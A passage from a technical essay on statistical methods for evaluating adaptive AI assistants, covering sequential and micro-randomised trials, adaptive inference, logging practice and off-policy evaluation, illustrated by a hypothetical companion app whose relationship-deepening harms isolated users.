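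The design is less common for digital products. The scoping review *Evaluation Methods Applied to Digital Health Interventions* found only one SMART, which tested a smartphone app that encouraged physical activity. There have been others since, including *Adaptive, Stepped‐Care for Cancer‐Related PTSD Symptoms in HCT Survivors* (2026), which compared digital and therapist-delivered care among 477 transplant recipients.

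No one seems to have published a SMART of a commercial AI assistant or companion app. The closest case is probably the pilot reported in *Feasibility of the “LvL UP” trial*, which tested a digital lifestyle coaching programme in Singapore for eight weeks. The pilot randomised participants again if they completed fewer than six coaching sessions in four weeks or rated the sessions below four out of five for usefulness.

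The lack of examples is not due to great technical difficulty. Norwood and colleagues explain that, when the odds are fixed, randomising people at each stage is equivalent to assigning each person to a whole regime on the first day. A company could therefore run a SMART by assigning each new user to one of four regimes, with the software it already uses to test two versions of a product. It would need to hide the week-four assignment until week four, as ADAPT-R did, and to measure wellbeing outside the app.

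However, companies would have to change the usual trigger for the second randomisation. More than three-quarters of the SMARTs in the review of 80 trials re-randomised people who had not responded to the first treatment, and the Singapore pilot treated low use as a sign of failure. In a companion app, the people who need to be randomised again may be those who respond most strongly.

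## Randomising many times per person, and testing systems that learn during the trial

A SMART of the companion app would randomise each user at most twice, but a real assistant chooses how to treat a user in every conversation. A *micro-randomised trial* suits such frequent choices because it randomises each participant's treatment at many decision points, often at least once a day.

The design grew out of health apps such as HeartSteps, which encourages inactive adults to move more. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) describes the first HeartSteps trial, in which 37 people took part for six weeks. Five times a day, the software sent a suggestion to walk or stretch with probability 0.6, unless the person was driving, already walking or offline. That made 210 decision points per person. An evaluator of the companion app could similarly randomise, at the start of each session,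 whether the system prompt includes a line telling the model to deepen the relationship.

### The effect of one departure from the routine

Sixty sessions allow more than a billion billion different sequences of actions, so almost no two users would go through the same one. The standard analysis therefore looks at one decision at a time. The *causal excursion effect* is the average difference an action makes to the next outcome when all earlier actions followed the trial's own randomisation. Let $Y_k$ be a short-term outcome measured soon after decision $k$, such as the user's mood that evening. The effect is

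$$\beta_k(s) = E\left[\,Y_k(\bar A_{k-1}, 1) - Y_k(\bar A_{k-1}, 0) \mid S_k = s,\ I_k = 1\right].$$

Here $\bar A_{k-1}$ stands for the earlier actions, $S_k$ for the facts about the user that the evaluator wants to examine separately, and $I_k = 1$ means the user was eligible for randomisation. Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, extend the idea to several actions and yes-or-no outcomes. They point out that the effect indicates whether taking the action more often than the trial did would improve the next outcome, not how always taking the action compares with never taking it.

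This average can hide harm in several ways. It includes earlier actions in the trial's proportions, so a trial with different probabilities may find a different effect. It combines users who differ in ways $S_k$ leaves out. An analysis that pools all sessions also gives more weight to heavy users. If isolated people are a tenth of users but chat three times as often as everyone else, they supply a quarter of the sessions. The average also excludes moments when the software could not or should not act. If the company excludes people who have mentioned suicidal thoughts, the trial cannot show how deepening affects them.

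### Centring and weighting

Evaluators usually estimate the effect with *weighted and centred least squares*. This is a regression that predicts each outcome from a summary of the user's history, $g(H_k)$, and from the action. It chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{users}} \sum_k I_k W_k \left[Y_k - g(H_k)^\top \alpha - (A_k - \tilde p_k)\, f(S_k)^\top \beta\right]^2, \qquad W_k = \frac{\tilde p_k(A_k)}{p_k(A_k \mid H_k)}.$$

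The action $A_k$ is 1 if the app deepens the relationship and 0 if it holds back. The weight's denominator is the trial's probability of choosing $A_k$. Its numerator uses a reference probability $\tilde p_k$, such as 0.5, which may depend only on the facts in $S_k$. The function $f$ describes how the effect varies with those facts, and setting $f$ to 1 gives a single average effect.

Centring means subtracting $\tilde p_k$ from the action. After weighting, the centred action averages zero among people with any given history, so it is uncorrelated with everything in that history. A poor summary of the history therefore makes the estimate of $\beta$ noisier but does not bias it in large samples. This matters for chat data because nobody knows the correct formula for predicting mood from weeks of conversation.

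The evaluator needs the weights when the trial's probabilities depend on facts outside $S_k$. For example, after a warm opening and a rise in use, the earlier version of the companion app deepened the relationship with 80% of isolated users but only 20% of the others. A plain comparison would make deepening appear to lower wellbeing by 1.01 points on average, whereas the weighted comparison gives the true average effect, a gain of 0.30 points. The evaluator can make this correction without knowing who is isolated, as long as the software recorded the probability it used each time.

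One person's sessions also resemble one another. Evaluators allow for this by calculating the standard error from the variation between users, with a formula called the *sandwich estimator*. This formula treats users as independent, which becomes a problem when the system learns from them.

### Harm hidden inside a good average

The companion app's week-four decision can serve as a single decision point. For users whose use has risen, the table shows the effect on wellbeing of deepening the relationship instead of holding back.

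| Users | After a warm opening | After a neutral opening | Average, openings split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | −6 | +1 | −2.5 |
| Others | +1 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Everyone | +0.30 | +0.55 | +0.425 |

With nothing in $S_k$, the excursion effect is +0.425, so deepening looks good. An evaluator can look for hidden harm by adding *moderators*, which are facts that may change the size or direction of the effect. Adding only the opening gives effects of +0.30 and +0.55, so deepening still looks good. Adding only isolation reveals an average loss of 2.5 points among isolated users, but wrongly suggests that deepening also harms them after a neutral opening. The loss of 6 points appears only when both moderators are included.

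Even the result for isolated users depends on how the trial assigned openings. If a share $w$ of them had a warm opening, the average effect of deepening on them is

$$-6w + 1(1 - w) = 1 - 7w.$$

A trial that gave warm openings to fewer than one in seven users would show that deepening helps isolated people on average. If the company then released the app with a warm opening for everyone, each isolated user whose use rose would lose 6 points from deepening.

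### A trial in a psychotherapy course

*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to a language-model system. For five weeks, 25 graduate students practised therapeutic skills by speaking to AI-simulated patients. After each session, the software picked one of four review activities with equal probability. Students reflected either on the session as a whole or on particular things they had said, with or without AI feedback suggesting alternatives. The software randomised the median student seven times.

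Students rated the practice 1.29 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they compared their own words with the AI's suggestions than when they reflected on the whole session without feedback (95% interval 0.29 to 2.29). The other two activities made no clear difference.

This estimate is probably too high. Because of a software fault, students did not see the reflection questions in 48% of the cases where the software picked a whole-session activity. Louie and colleagues treated those cases as ineligible. But eligibility should be settled before randomisation, and this exclusion depended on which activity the software picked. When they counted every session as assigned, the difference was 1.00 point (0.32 to 1.67). Ratings were also missing for 80 of the 171 sessions, and students may have been more willing to rate activities they liked.

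Students asked fewer good questions in the practice session after the highest-rated activity, according to an automated classifier. This was one of two statistically significant results among 12 comparisons of skills, and both were unfavourable. Two such results could easily be chance, and students trying out new techniques may ask fewer questions anyway. Still, a trial that measured only ratings would have missed this possible drawback.

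A trial of 25 people can detect an effect because each student serves partly as their own comparison. For $n$ people with $m$ sessions each, split evenly between two actions, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + 4\sigma^2/m}{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a person's outcomes from session to session and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the effect between people. With 50 isolated users, $\sigma = 10$ and $\sigma_b = 3$, the standard error falls from 1.5 points with four sessions each to 0.6 with 40. It can never fall below 0.4, however many sessions there are, because 50 people are still only a small sample of isolated users.

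### Harm that builds up slowly

Suppose that deepening lifts an isolated user's mood by half a point each evening, but each such session also slightly weakens their ties to friends and lowers their wellbeing at 12 weeks by 0.1 points. Sixty such sessions would lower it by 6 points. A micro-randomised trial that measures mood every evening would find a steady benefit, even if it followed participants for longer. At any session, users who get the deepening line and users who don't have had the same number of earlier ones on average, so the accumulated damage lowers both groups' scores equally and cancels out of the comparison.

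Qian's *distal causal excursion effect* replaces the short-term outcome with one measured at the end of the trial:

$$\tau_k(s) = E\left[\,Y(D_k^1) - Y(D_k^0) \mid S_k = s\right].$$

Under $D_k^1$, the system follows the trial's own randomisation, except that it takes the action at decision $k$ if the user is eligible. Under $D_k^0$, it does not take the action at decision $k$. Later decisions are randomised as usual, so the effect includes the action's later consequences, such as making the user ineligible for later treatment.

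Qian estimated this effect in the first HeartSteps trial, using the average daily step count in week six as the outcome. A suggestion in the first five weeks raised that count by an estimated 69 steps (95% interval −107 to 245). In a model where the effect changes steadily over time, the first suggestion added an estimated 344 steps a day (−74 to 761), and later ones added less. That would be a large effect for one notification sent five weeks earlier. Qian discusses why early prompts might matter more for forming habits. The explanation is plausible, but the data hardly support it, because the interval for the change over time also includes zero.

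Distal effects also depend on how often the trial delivers the treatment. Qian gives a formula for treatments that wear people out when they come in succession. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each deepening session adds 0.05 points to final wellbeing, but every pair of consecutive ones subtracts 0.1. If a random 20% of sessions are deepening sessions, the effect of one more is 0.05 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = +0.01. If half of them are, the effect is −0.05. A company that ran the first trial might conclude that deepening is harmless and deepen every session. Over 100 sessions, each user would lose 4.9 points (100 × 0.05 − 99 × 0.1).

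Slow harm is also hard to detect when every participant gets a similar mixture of actions. In the earlier example, isolated users lose 0.1 points per deepening session. If 200 of them have 60 sessions each, and each session has a 50% chance of being a deepening one, nearly all will get between 22 and 38 deepening sessions. With a standard deviation of 10 points in final wellbeing, the standard error of the effect per session is 0.18, so the trial has about an 8% chance of detecting the harm. A trial with 44 isolated users who always get the deepening line and 44 who never do has an 80% chance of detecting it. Micro-randomisation is therefore a poor way to study gradual decline, though it works well for immediate reactions.

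### Combining slow and fast randomisation

An evaluator who needs to study both can randomise on two timescales. Li, Nahum-Shani and Dempsey (2026), in *Evaluating Time-Varying Treatment Effects in Hybrid SMART-MRT Designs*, analyse M-Bridge, a study of drinking among 591 first-year students in the United States. The slow part, a SMART, randomised students to receive an online programme either before term or during the first month. It later randomised the 158 who reported heavy drinking to either an email listing sources of help or an invitation to chat with an online health coach. The fast part randomised whether fortnightly reminders to record drinking stressed benefits to the student or to other people.

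With this design, an evaluator can estimate the effect of a fast action under a fixed slow regime and its average effect across all regimes. In the companion app, the evaluator could assign each user to frequent or rare deepening for three months as the slow part, and vary the wording from session to session as the fast part. Wellbeing at three months would show the gradual effect, and mood after each session would show which wording people react badly to.

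Li and colleagues show that the standard analysis of micro-randomised trials can give wrong results in this design because it doesn't account for only some people entering the second slow randomisation. In one simulated case, its 95% intervals contained the true effect 75% of the time, compared with 97% for their method, which combines SMART weights with centring.

Comparing only the people who are still eligible for a message can be misleading, because earlier treatment may affect who stays eligible. Students in M-Bridge stopped getting reminders once they reported heavy drinking. If the early programme prevented heavy drinking, the students still getting reminders in week six would be a different mix of people in the early and late groups. Li and colleagues therefore average over all students, so they estimate the effect of the rule "send this reminder if the student is still eligible"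 instead of the effect among eligible students only. A companion app that stops randomising users in crisis would need the same approach.

Such estimates can be imprecise, as the results for 428 of the students show. Students' highest 24-hour intake averaged 4.5 drinks under the late programme with a coach for heavy drinkers, and 3.4 under the late programme with an email. The 95% intervals were 3.3 to 5.8 and 2.3 to 4.6, so the study does not establish that coaching was worse.

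### When the system learns from its participants

The randomisation rules discussed so far are fixed before the trial starts. Some systems change their rules as results come in, and many of these *pool* data across users. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022), in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data*, note that several health trials have used pooling because it lets an algorithm learn faster. But pooling also causes interference, because one person's treatment then depends on how others responded.

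Suppose that 1,000 isolated users who had a warm opening use the companion app in spring, and the app deepens the relationship with a random half of them. It then compares the two halves' average satisfaction ratings. For every 0.1 points by which the deepened half's average is higher, the app raises the probability of deepening by 10 percentage points for another 1,000 such users in summer. People actually rate both versions equally on average, so the probability should stay at 50%. But if ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, chance will typically move the difference between the halves by about 0.063 points, and the summer probability by 6.3 percentage points. Deepening lowers each of these users' wellbeing by 6 points, so chance in spring typically shifts average wellbeing in summer by 0.38 points.

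An evaluator who treats the summer users as independent would divide the standard deviation of 10 by $\sqrt{1000}$ and report a standard error of 0.32. The correct figure is

$$\sqrt{0.32^2 + 0.38^2} = 0.49.$$

The evaluator's 95% interval would contain the true value only 79% of the time. Recruiting more people in both seasons would not raise that percentage, because both sources of error shrink at the same rate.

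Zhang and colleagues' remedy is the *adaptive sandwich estimator*. In effect, it calculates how much the final estimate would change if the algorithm had learned something slightly different, and adds the resulting uncertainty to the usual standard error. In this example, that supplies the missing 0.38. The correction remains valid even if the algorithm's model of users is wrong, which is useful because designers often choose simple models that ignore delayed effects.

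The correction requires that there are many users, that they influence each other only through the algorithm, and that the algorithm's policy settles towards a fixed target as the number of users grows. The last condition would fail if the companion app instead gave all its summer users whichever version had the higher rating in spring. The summer average would then be −5 or +1 depending on luck, and nobody could tell from one trial's data that the other result had been equally likely.

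Giving each group of users a separate copy of the system avoids this problem if the evaluator treats each copy as one observation, but it requires many groups. A less demanding option is to let the system learn, freeze it, and test the frozen version on new people. The ordinary methods then apply, but the result covers only what the system learned before it was frozen.

### Telling personalisation from noise

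A learning system may also appear to have adapted to people when it has only responded to random variation. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined this problem in a later HeartSteps trial, where an algorithm used a form of Thompson sampling to learn when to send suggestions.

The algorithm's forecasts for some of the 91 users seemed to show that it had learned what worked for each of them, but the forecasts alone aren't enough to establish this. For one person, the forecast benefit of a suggestion stayed above zero after the first few days. For another, it was mostly positive at times of day when the person's activity was usually steady and mostly negative when their activity varied.

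But forecasts based on accumulating data tend to stay where early luck puts them. If suggestions had no effect and each forecast were simply a running average of noise, about one user in five would have forecasts above zero at least 90% of the time. That would be about 19 of the 91 users. The real algorithm is more complicated, so Ghosh and colleagues propose a test in three steps:

1. Define a score for the pattern, and count how many users show it.
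2. Build a simulation from the trial's data in which the pattern has no real basis, for example one where suggestions never help. Rerun the algorithm many times on these simulated users.
3. Compare the real count with the counts from the reruns.

In the simplified case, finding the pattern in 22 users would be weak evidence, because more than one rerun in five would produce at least that many, but finding it in 30 would be good evidence, because fewer than one rerun in 100 would do so. The evaluator can apply the same test to one person by comparing their score with the scores of their simulated counterparts.

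The test only works if the simulation is realistic. If the simulation leaves out slow changes in people's habits, for example, the algorithm may respond to those changes in the real data and appear to have learned about individuals. A positive result also doesn't mean the personalisation was good for anyone. In the companion app, an evaluator could count the isolated users for whom the system came to favour deepening, then rerun the system in a simulation where isolated people respond like everyone else. A much higher count in the real data would be a warning that the system had learned to target isolated users. A negative result would not show that users were safe, because the system can treat people just as badly by chance.

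### Checking what the system delivered

Before estimating any effect, the evaluator should check that the software did what its designers intended. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) reports this check for another part of HeartSteps, which sent messages to people who had been sitting for too long. The algorithm did not learn during the trial. It was meant to send an average of 1.5 messages a day, spread evenly over the times when a person was inactive and available.

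Spreading the messages would be easy if the number of times someone would be inactive were known in advance. With 20 such moments in a four-hour block and a target of half a message, the software could use a probability of 0.5/20, or 0.025, each time. Because the number isn't known, the algorithm starts with a set expected number of messages, subtracts the probabilities it has already used, and divides the remainder by one plus a forecast of the inactive moments still to come.

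The 82 participants received an average of 1.49 messages a day, almost exactly the target. But the most active participants averaged 1.1, while less active participants who sat for at least eight hours a day averaged 2.0. Those most often eligible got the most messages. A companion app with an average limit on deepening messages could fail in the same way, by meeting the limit overall while sending most of the messages to its heaviest users.

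Meng and colleagues also found several faults in the software and its records. A time-zone error made the algorithm use its minimum probability, 0.005, at some decision points. They excluded the 5.4% of blocks most affected, so the figure of 1.49 describes the algorithm when it was working properly and leaves out some of what participants received. The database also combined four reasons for being unavailable into a single yes-or-no entry. One of those reasons was having received a message in the past hour, so the evaluators could not easily separate people's behaviour from the algorithm's effect on their availability.

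### What to log

Another fault in HeartSteps affected the learning algorithm. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, explain that recent step counts sometimes arrived late, so the algorithm filled in estimates and acted on those. The real counts overwrote the estimates when they arrived. This made the records of participants' steps more accurate but erased the data the algorithm had acted on, so researchers could not reconstruct some of its decisions.

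Their advice is to log everything needed to replay each decision, and to confirm during the trial that the replay works. In two other health trials, Oralytics (on toothbrushing) and MiWaves (on cannabis use), the team recalculated the algorithm's parameters after each update and checked them against the logs. For an adaptive assistant, the log should include:

- the full prompt as the model received it, including the memories retrieved at that moment, even if the user or the software later changed them
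- the available actions, the probability of each, and the one chosen
- each reason for ineligibility, as a separate entry
- the versions of the model, system prompt and memory software
- for a system that learns, its parameters before and after every update, the data it used, and any random seeds
- every failure, and what the system did instead

The last item matters because failures are common. In the MiWaves pilot, the algorithm and the rest of the software shared a computer, ran short of memory and crashed. In Oralytics, the plan was to choose between the options with equal probability whenever the algorithm could not get its data. This kept the service running and gave each fallback decision a known probability, so those decisions could still be used in the analysis.

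Exact replay may be impossible when an outside company hosts the language model, because the same prompt can produce different words. The evaluator can still analyse the trial if the randomised action is an instruction in the prompt, since the evaluator's own software chooses the instruction and can record it. But full prompts contain very private material, and participants may ask the company to delete it. The evaluator should explain in advance what will be kept.

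### When the company replaces the model

Trials normally forbid changes to the treatment once they have begun, but some changes are unavoidable. Halfway through the MiWaves pilot, the developers found that the algorithm was getting the time of day wrong. They fixed it, gave the new version its own number and recorded the switch, so that they could trace each decision to the version that produced it. Ghosh and colleagues warn that suppliers of commercial components may also change them without notice. A developer that relies on another company's language model faces this risk, because the model could easily be replaced before a 12-week trial ends.

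A result from the old model is still true of that model, but whether it applies to the new one depends on what the trial randomised. The feedback in Louie and colleagues' trial came from a customised version of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. Their finding that students value comparing their own words with a suggestion may well hold for a better model, because it concerns how people learn. The size of the benefit probably depends on how good the suggestions are.

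An evaluator can first give the new model the logged prompts from the trial and check whether its replies differ from the old model's, especially for isolated users. If they do, the old estimates are a weak guide to the new model. Similar replies are only partly reassuring, because each logged conversation contains the user's reactions to the old model, and the new one may influence people differently over several weeks.

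A better test is to randomise when existing users move to the new model and compare those who have moved with those still waiting. This measures the effect of the switch on people whose memories and habits come from the old model. New users have no such history, so they need a separate trial. If the system also learns, the company has to decide whether to release the policy as it stood at the end of the trial or an algorithm that keeps changing. A trial of the learning algorithm does not directly evaluate the frozen policy, and testing only the frozen policy cannot show what the algorithm will learn next.

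## Estimating an untried policy from logged conversations

A company that wants to change its assistant usually has records of how thousands of people fared with the current version. *Off-policy evaluation* uses these records to estimate the value of a different policy without exposing anyone to it. The method is inexpensive, but it works well only if the current version sometimes did what the new policy would do.

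Suppose the companion app has logs of 10,000 users. The app opened warmly with a random half of them. When someone's use rose by week four, the app deepened the relationship with probability 0.1 and otherwise held back. The company wants to know the value of always opening warmly and always deepening the relationship when use rises. The *logging policy*, $\pi_b$, is the policy that produced the data, and the *target policy*, $\pi_e$, is the one being evaluated. The *propensity* is the probability the logging policy assigned to the action the app took.

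### Reweighting the logs

The chance that a user goes through a particular trajectory $\tau$ depends on the system's choices and on the user's reactions:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = P(h_1) \prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi(a_k \mid h_k)\, P(h_{k+1} \mid h_k, a_k).$$

The last factor covers everything that happens between one decision and the next, including the outcome after the final decision. It is the same under both policies. If the evaluator divides the trajectory's probability under the target policy by its probability under the logging policy, the user's reactions cancel. What remains is a weight that depends only on the system:

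$$w = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\pi_e(a_k \mid h_k)}{\pi_b(a_k \mid h_k)}, \qquad E_b[wY] = \sum_\tau p_b(\tau)\, \frac{p_e(\tau)}{p_b(\tau)}\, Y(\tau) = V(\pi_e).$$

The mean of $wY$ over the logged users therefore estimates the target policy's value. This method, *trajectory importance sampling*, uses the same weights as the analysis of a SMART.

In the companion logs, about 5,000 users had a warm opening. The 2,500 whose use did not rise each get a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. Of the 2,500 whose use rose, the app deepened the relationship with 250, who each get a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20. Everyone else gets a weight of 0, because the target policy would have treated them differently. Ignoring chance variation, the estimate is 250 × 20 × 0.85 / 10,000 = 0.425, which is the true value.

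The estimator is unbiased if the propensities are correct and the usual assumptions of ignorability and support hold. Its weakness is variance, because a few people with large weights can dominate the result. The *effective sample size* measures this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{2{,}500 \times 2^2 + 250 \times 20^2} \approx 909.$$

The 10,000 logs are about as informative as a trial that gave the new policy to 909 people. Only 25 isolated users went through the harmful combination, the same number as in the SMART of 2,000 people. If the app had deepened with probability 0.01, the effective sample would have been 99, and two or three isolated users would have gone through that combination. With probability 0.5, the effective sample would have been 3,333, including 125 such users.

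The loss grows quickly with the number of decisions. The table shows the case where the logging policy chose between two actions with equal probability each time and the target policy always picks a particular one.

| Decisions | Weight of a user who matches throughout | Expected matches in 10,000 logs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 312 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.01 |

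With 20 decisions, about one log in a million matches the target policy on every decision. A company with 10,000 logs has a 99% chance of finding no match, in which case its estimate is zero regardless of the policy's true value. If there is a match, there is usually only one, and the estimate is that user's outcome multiplied by about 105. The method is still unbiased, meaning its estimates would average out to the true value over many sets of logs, but that doesn't make the estimate from a single set reliable.

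If the outcome is a sum of scores recorded along the way, $Y = \sum_k R_k$, the evaluator can do better. A score from week five cannot depend on what the system does in week ten, so its weight needs to cover only the first five decisions:

$$\hat V_{\text{PD}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \sum_k w_{i,1:k}\, R_{ik}.$$

This is *per-decision importance sampling*. It is also unbiased, because the ratios it leaves out average 1, and its variance is usually lower. With weekly decisions at even odds, the estimate for week five would use about 312 people. The method does not help with wellbeing measured once at the end, which is where slow-building harm appears.

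The *self-normalised* form divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of users:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose everyone scores exactly 60 on a wellbeing scale, and by chance the app deepened with 270 of the warm-opening users instead of 250. The weights then add up to 10,400, and ordinary importance sampling gives 62.4, while the self-normalised form gives 60. The self-normalised estimate has a small bias that disappears as the sample grows, and usually a much lower variance. It also always stays within the range of the observed outcomes, so it can look reasonable even when one user has nearly all the weight and the estimate is close to that user's score.

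### Predicting outcomes instead

*Fitted Q-evaluation* replaces the weights with predictions. Like Q-learning, it works backwards from the last decision, but it follows the target policy's action instead of the best one. The analyst fits a regression $\hat Q_K(h, a)$ that predicts the outcome from the history and the last action. Averaging over the target policy's actions gives a predicted value for each history, which the analyst then tries to predict from the decision before:

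$$\hat V_k(h) = \sum_a \pi_e(a \mid h)\, \hat Q_k(h, a), \qquad \hat Q_{k-1}(h, a) \approx E\left[\hat V_k(H_k) \mid H_{k-1} = h, A_{k-1} = a\right].$$

The estimate is the average of $\hat V_1$ over users' starting histories. Its variance is low because no user has a large weight, such as 20 or a million. Its bias depends on the regression, which produces predictions even where there are no data.

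Suppose the regression for users whose use rose only adds separate effects of isolation, the opening and deepening. When fitted to the companion logs, it estimates the regime's value at 0.48, close to the true 0.425. But it predicts that isolated users who get a warm opening and deepening will gain 0.9 points, when they actually lose 5. These 25 people are only one in 200 of those whose use rose, so they have little effect on the fit.

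The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the predictions and uses the weights to correct them:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \left[ \hat V_1(H_{i1}) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,1:k} \left( \hat V_{k+1}(H_{i,k+1}) - \hat Q_k(H_{ik}, A_{ik}) \right) \right],$$

where $\hat V_{K+1}$ is the observed outcome $Y$. In large samples it is correct if either the propensities or the predictions are. Here the correction brings the overall estimate from 0.48 back to 0.425. For isolated users as a group, it changes a predicted gain of 0.45 points into a loss of 2.5. With a standard deviation of 10 points in wellbeing, the 95% interval for that loss is about 0.4 to 4.6 points, so these logs could only just reveal the harm.

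Good predictions reduce the variance because the weights multiply smaller errors, but the weights remain. When hardly any logged behaviour resembles what the target policy would do, most weights are close to zero and the correction disappears. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) prove in *OTROPE* that the doubly robust estimator then usually keeps the prediction model's bias, while occasional huge weights still give it a high variance.

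### Estimating the tail

The same weights can recover the whole distribution of outcomes. The estimated share of users who would score $y$ or less under the target policy is

$$\hat F(y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i w_i\, \mathbf{1}[Y_i \le y],$$

and tail risk, the median and other summaries follow from it. In 2021, Yash Chandak and colleagues published a general method of this kind with confidence bounds, and Audrey Huang and colleagues published one for systems that make a single decision per user.

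In the companion logs, the 25 harmed users have a combined weight of 500 out of 10,000, so the estimated tail risk at 5% is −5, which is correct. But the estimate depends entirely on those 25 users. The logs could easily have included only 20 of them by chance, and the estimate would then have been −4.

Clipping the weights, a common remedy for high variance, makes this worse. Clipping replaces any weight above a limit with the limit itself. With a limit of 10, the harmed users would seem to be 2.5% of the population instead of 5%. The largest weights belong to people who got treatment that the old system rarely gave, and those are the people a safety evaluation most needs to count. Evaluators who clip should report the tail with and without clipping.

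### Checking that the logs can answer the question

According to *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026), existing methods cannot evaluate actions that the logging policy never tried. The usual warning signs can fail to reveal such gaps. Suppose the old app had a safety rule against deepening the relationship with isolated users, and the new policy drops that rule, so the logs contain no examples of the resulting harm. The estimated value rises from 0.425 to 0.675, while the effective sample size, one of the usual warning signs, barely changes (909 to 903).

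Comparing average weights can catch the problem. Weights should average 1 because they only change how much each kind of trajectory counts. Here they average 0.95 over all users, which chance could explain, but only 0.5 among isolated users, which is too low to be chance. The evaluator should therefore check the average weight and effective sample size within each at-risk group, and count the real people on each complete path.

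Logs can include every situation and every action often and still be too few to evaluate an untried policy. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, constructs a small maze with two corridors that look identical. The logging policy visits both corridors often and gives every action at least a one-in-six chance. The target policy goes straight at every step, and its value depends on which corridor the first step leads to. Any detour through a gate erases that information, so only logs with no detours are useful. Even the best possible estimator needs 43 logs to be right 90% of the time in a four-step maze, 1,110 for 12 steps and 143,982 for 24.

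Jajoo chose this example to be as bad as possible, and most logs will be less extreme. But the companion app has the same structure on a smaller scale. Its logs contain 1,000 isolated users, 5,000 warm openings and 500 cases of deepening, but all three occur together in only 25 people.

As a final check, the evaluator can test the method on an effect the company has already measured. If an earlier trial measured the effect of a warmer opening, the evaluator can estimate that effect from logs that predate the trial and compare the two results. A large discrepancy is a good reason to distrust the method on an untried policy. Agreement is weaker evidence for trusting it, since the untried policy may differ more from the old one than the warmer opening did.

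### Why language models make this harder

These calculations treat deepening as one of two actions, but a language model chooses among an enormous number of possible replies, few of which recur. Suppose a new model gives each word-piece of a logged reply a probability 2% lower than the old model did. A reply of 500 word-pieces then has a weight of $0.98^{500}$, or about 0.00004.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in programs that use a language model to complete tasks over many steps. The weights of whole trajectories spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. On a question-answering task scored from 0 to 1, one doubly robust estimate had a magnitude of about $6 \times 10^{20}$.

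Support can also fail completely, as when a model always picks its most likely next word. It then gives only one reply to each prompt, so the logs contain no data on how users would react to any other. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, a study of ranked recommendations, treats this as the extreme case of missing support. It compensates by using the randomness in users' clicks, but chat has no obvious equivalent.

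The propensities are also often missing, because companies that provide models online may not reveal the probabilities behind each reply. An evaluator can estimate them from the logs, but an error in a small propensity changes the weight a lot. If the true propensity is 0.02 and the estimate is 0.04, the weight is half what it should be.

The best solution, which is possible only before the data are collected, is for the company to randomise a few instructions in the system prompt and log their probabilities, as in a micro-randomised trial. The evaluator then does not need the probability of the response's wording. The choice of probabilities can greatly affect how much data is needed. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) reports that, in a simulated recommender with 10,000 items, 1,000 observations concentrated on promising items were as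 informative about the target policy as 100,000 spread evenly.

For a yes-or-no outcome and a known target policy, they find that the best logging policy chooses each action with probability proportional to

$$\pi_e(a \mid x)\sqrt{\mu(a, x)},$$

where $\mu$ is the chance of the outcome in context $x$. They have outcomes such as playing a song in mind. If the outcome is a crisis, the same formula favours the actions most likely to cause one, so the most informative logs are also the most dangerous to collect. An evaluator of a companion app should accept less precision and put a limit on how often isolated users get the risky action.

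Without randomised logs, researchers try to make replies comparable by grouping those with similar meanings. Xiang and colleagues start with human ratings of an older model's replies and a language model's predicted ratings of a newer model's replies. They represent every prompt and reply as numbers that capture its meaning, then reweight the older replies to resemble the newer ones. They use the prediction errors on the reweighted older replies to correct the predicted ratings of the newer ones.

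Xiang and colleagues tested the method on public comparisons of chatbots by estimating how often people would prefer GPT-4's reply to a rival's. Their estimates were off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for a doubly robust estimator using the same predictions. The method assumes that prediction errors are similar for prompts and replies with similar meanings. In the companion example, the same deepening message helps an isolated user after a neutral opening but harms one after a warm opening, so the assumption holds only if the numbers representing prompts and replies also capture the relevant history. The method covers single replies, and its developers leave longer conversations to future work.

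*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) similarly spreads each observation over neighbouring sentences, which avoids huge weights but introduces some bias. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, 2026) takes the $m$th root of each turn's weight, where $m$ is the number of word-pieces. This moves weights closer to 1, so the weight of 0.00004 above becomes 0.98. The change makes training more stable but is unsuitable for evaluation, because with every weight close to 1, the estimate would mostly describe the old policy.

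Replaying logged conversations through the new model avoids weights, but the model then responds to a history it didn't produce. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark of conversations in which models use software tools, scores each turn after a fixed, correct history. The paper warns that a model may pick up the style of the earlier turns and so do better on later ones than it would in a conversation of its own. A replay also leaves out the new model's influence on the user over time.

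Even with many real conversations, researchers may only be able to score individual turns. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) used 1,600 real dialogues between pharmacists and patients to train a model to ask better questions, and another 400 to evaluate it. Because there was no faithful simulator of patients, the offline evaluation measured whether the model asked the right question and stopped at the right time, not whether patients would have been better off.

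### Reasons that the logs leave out

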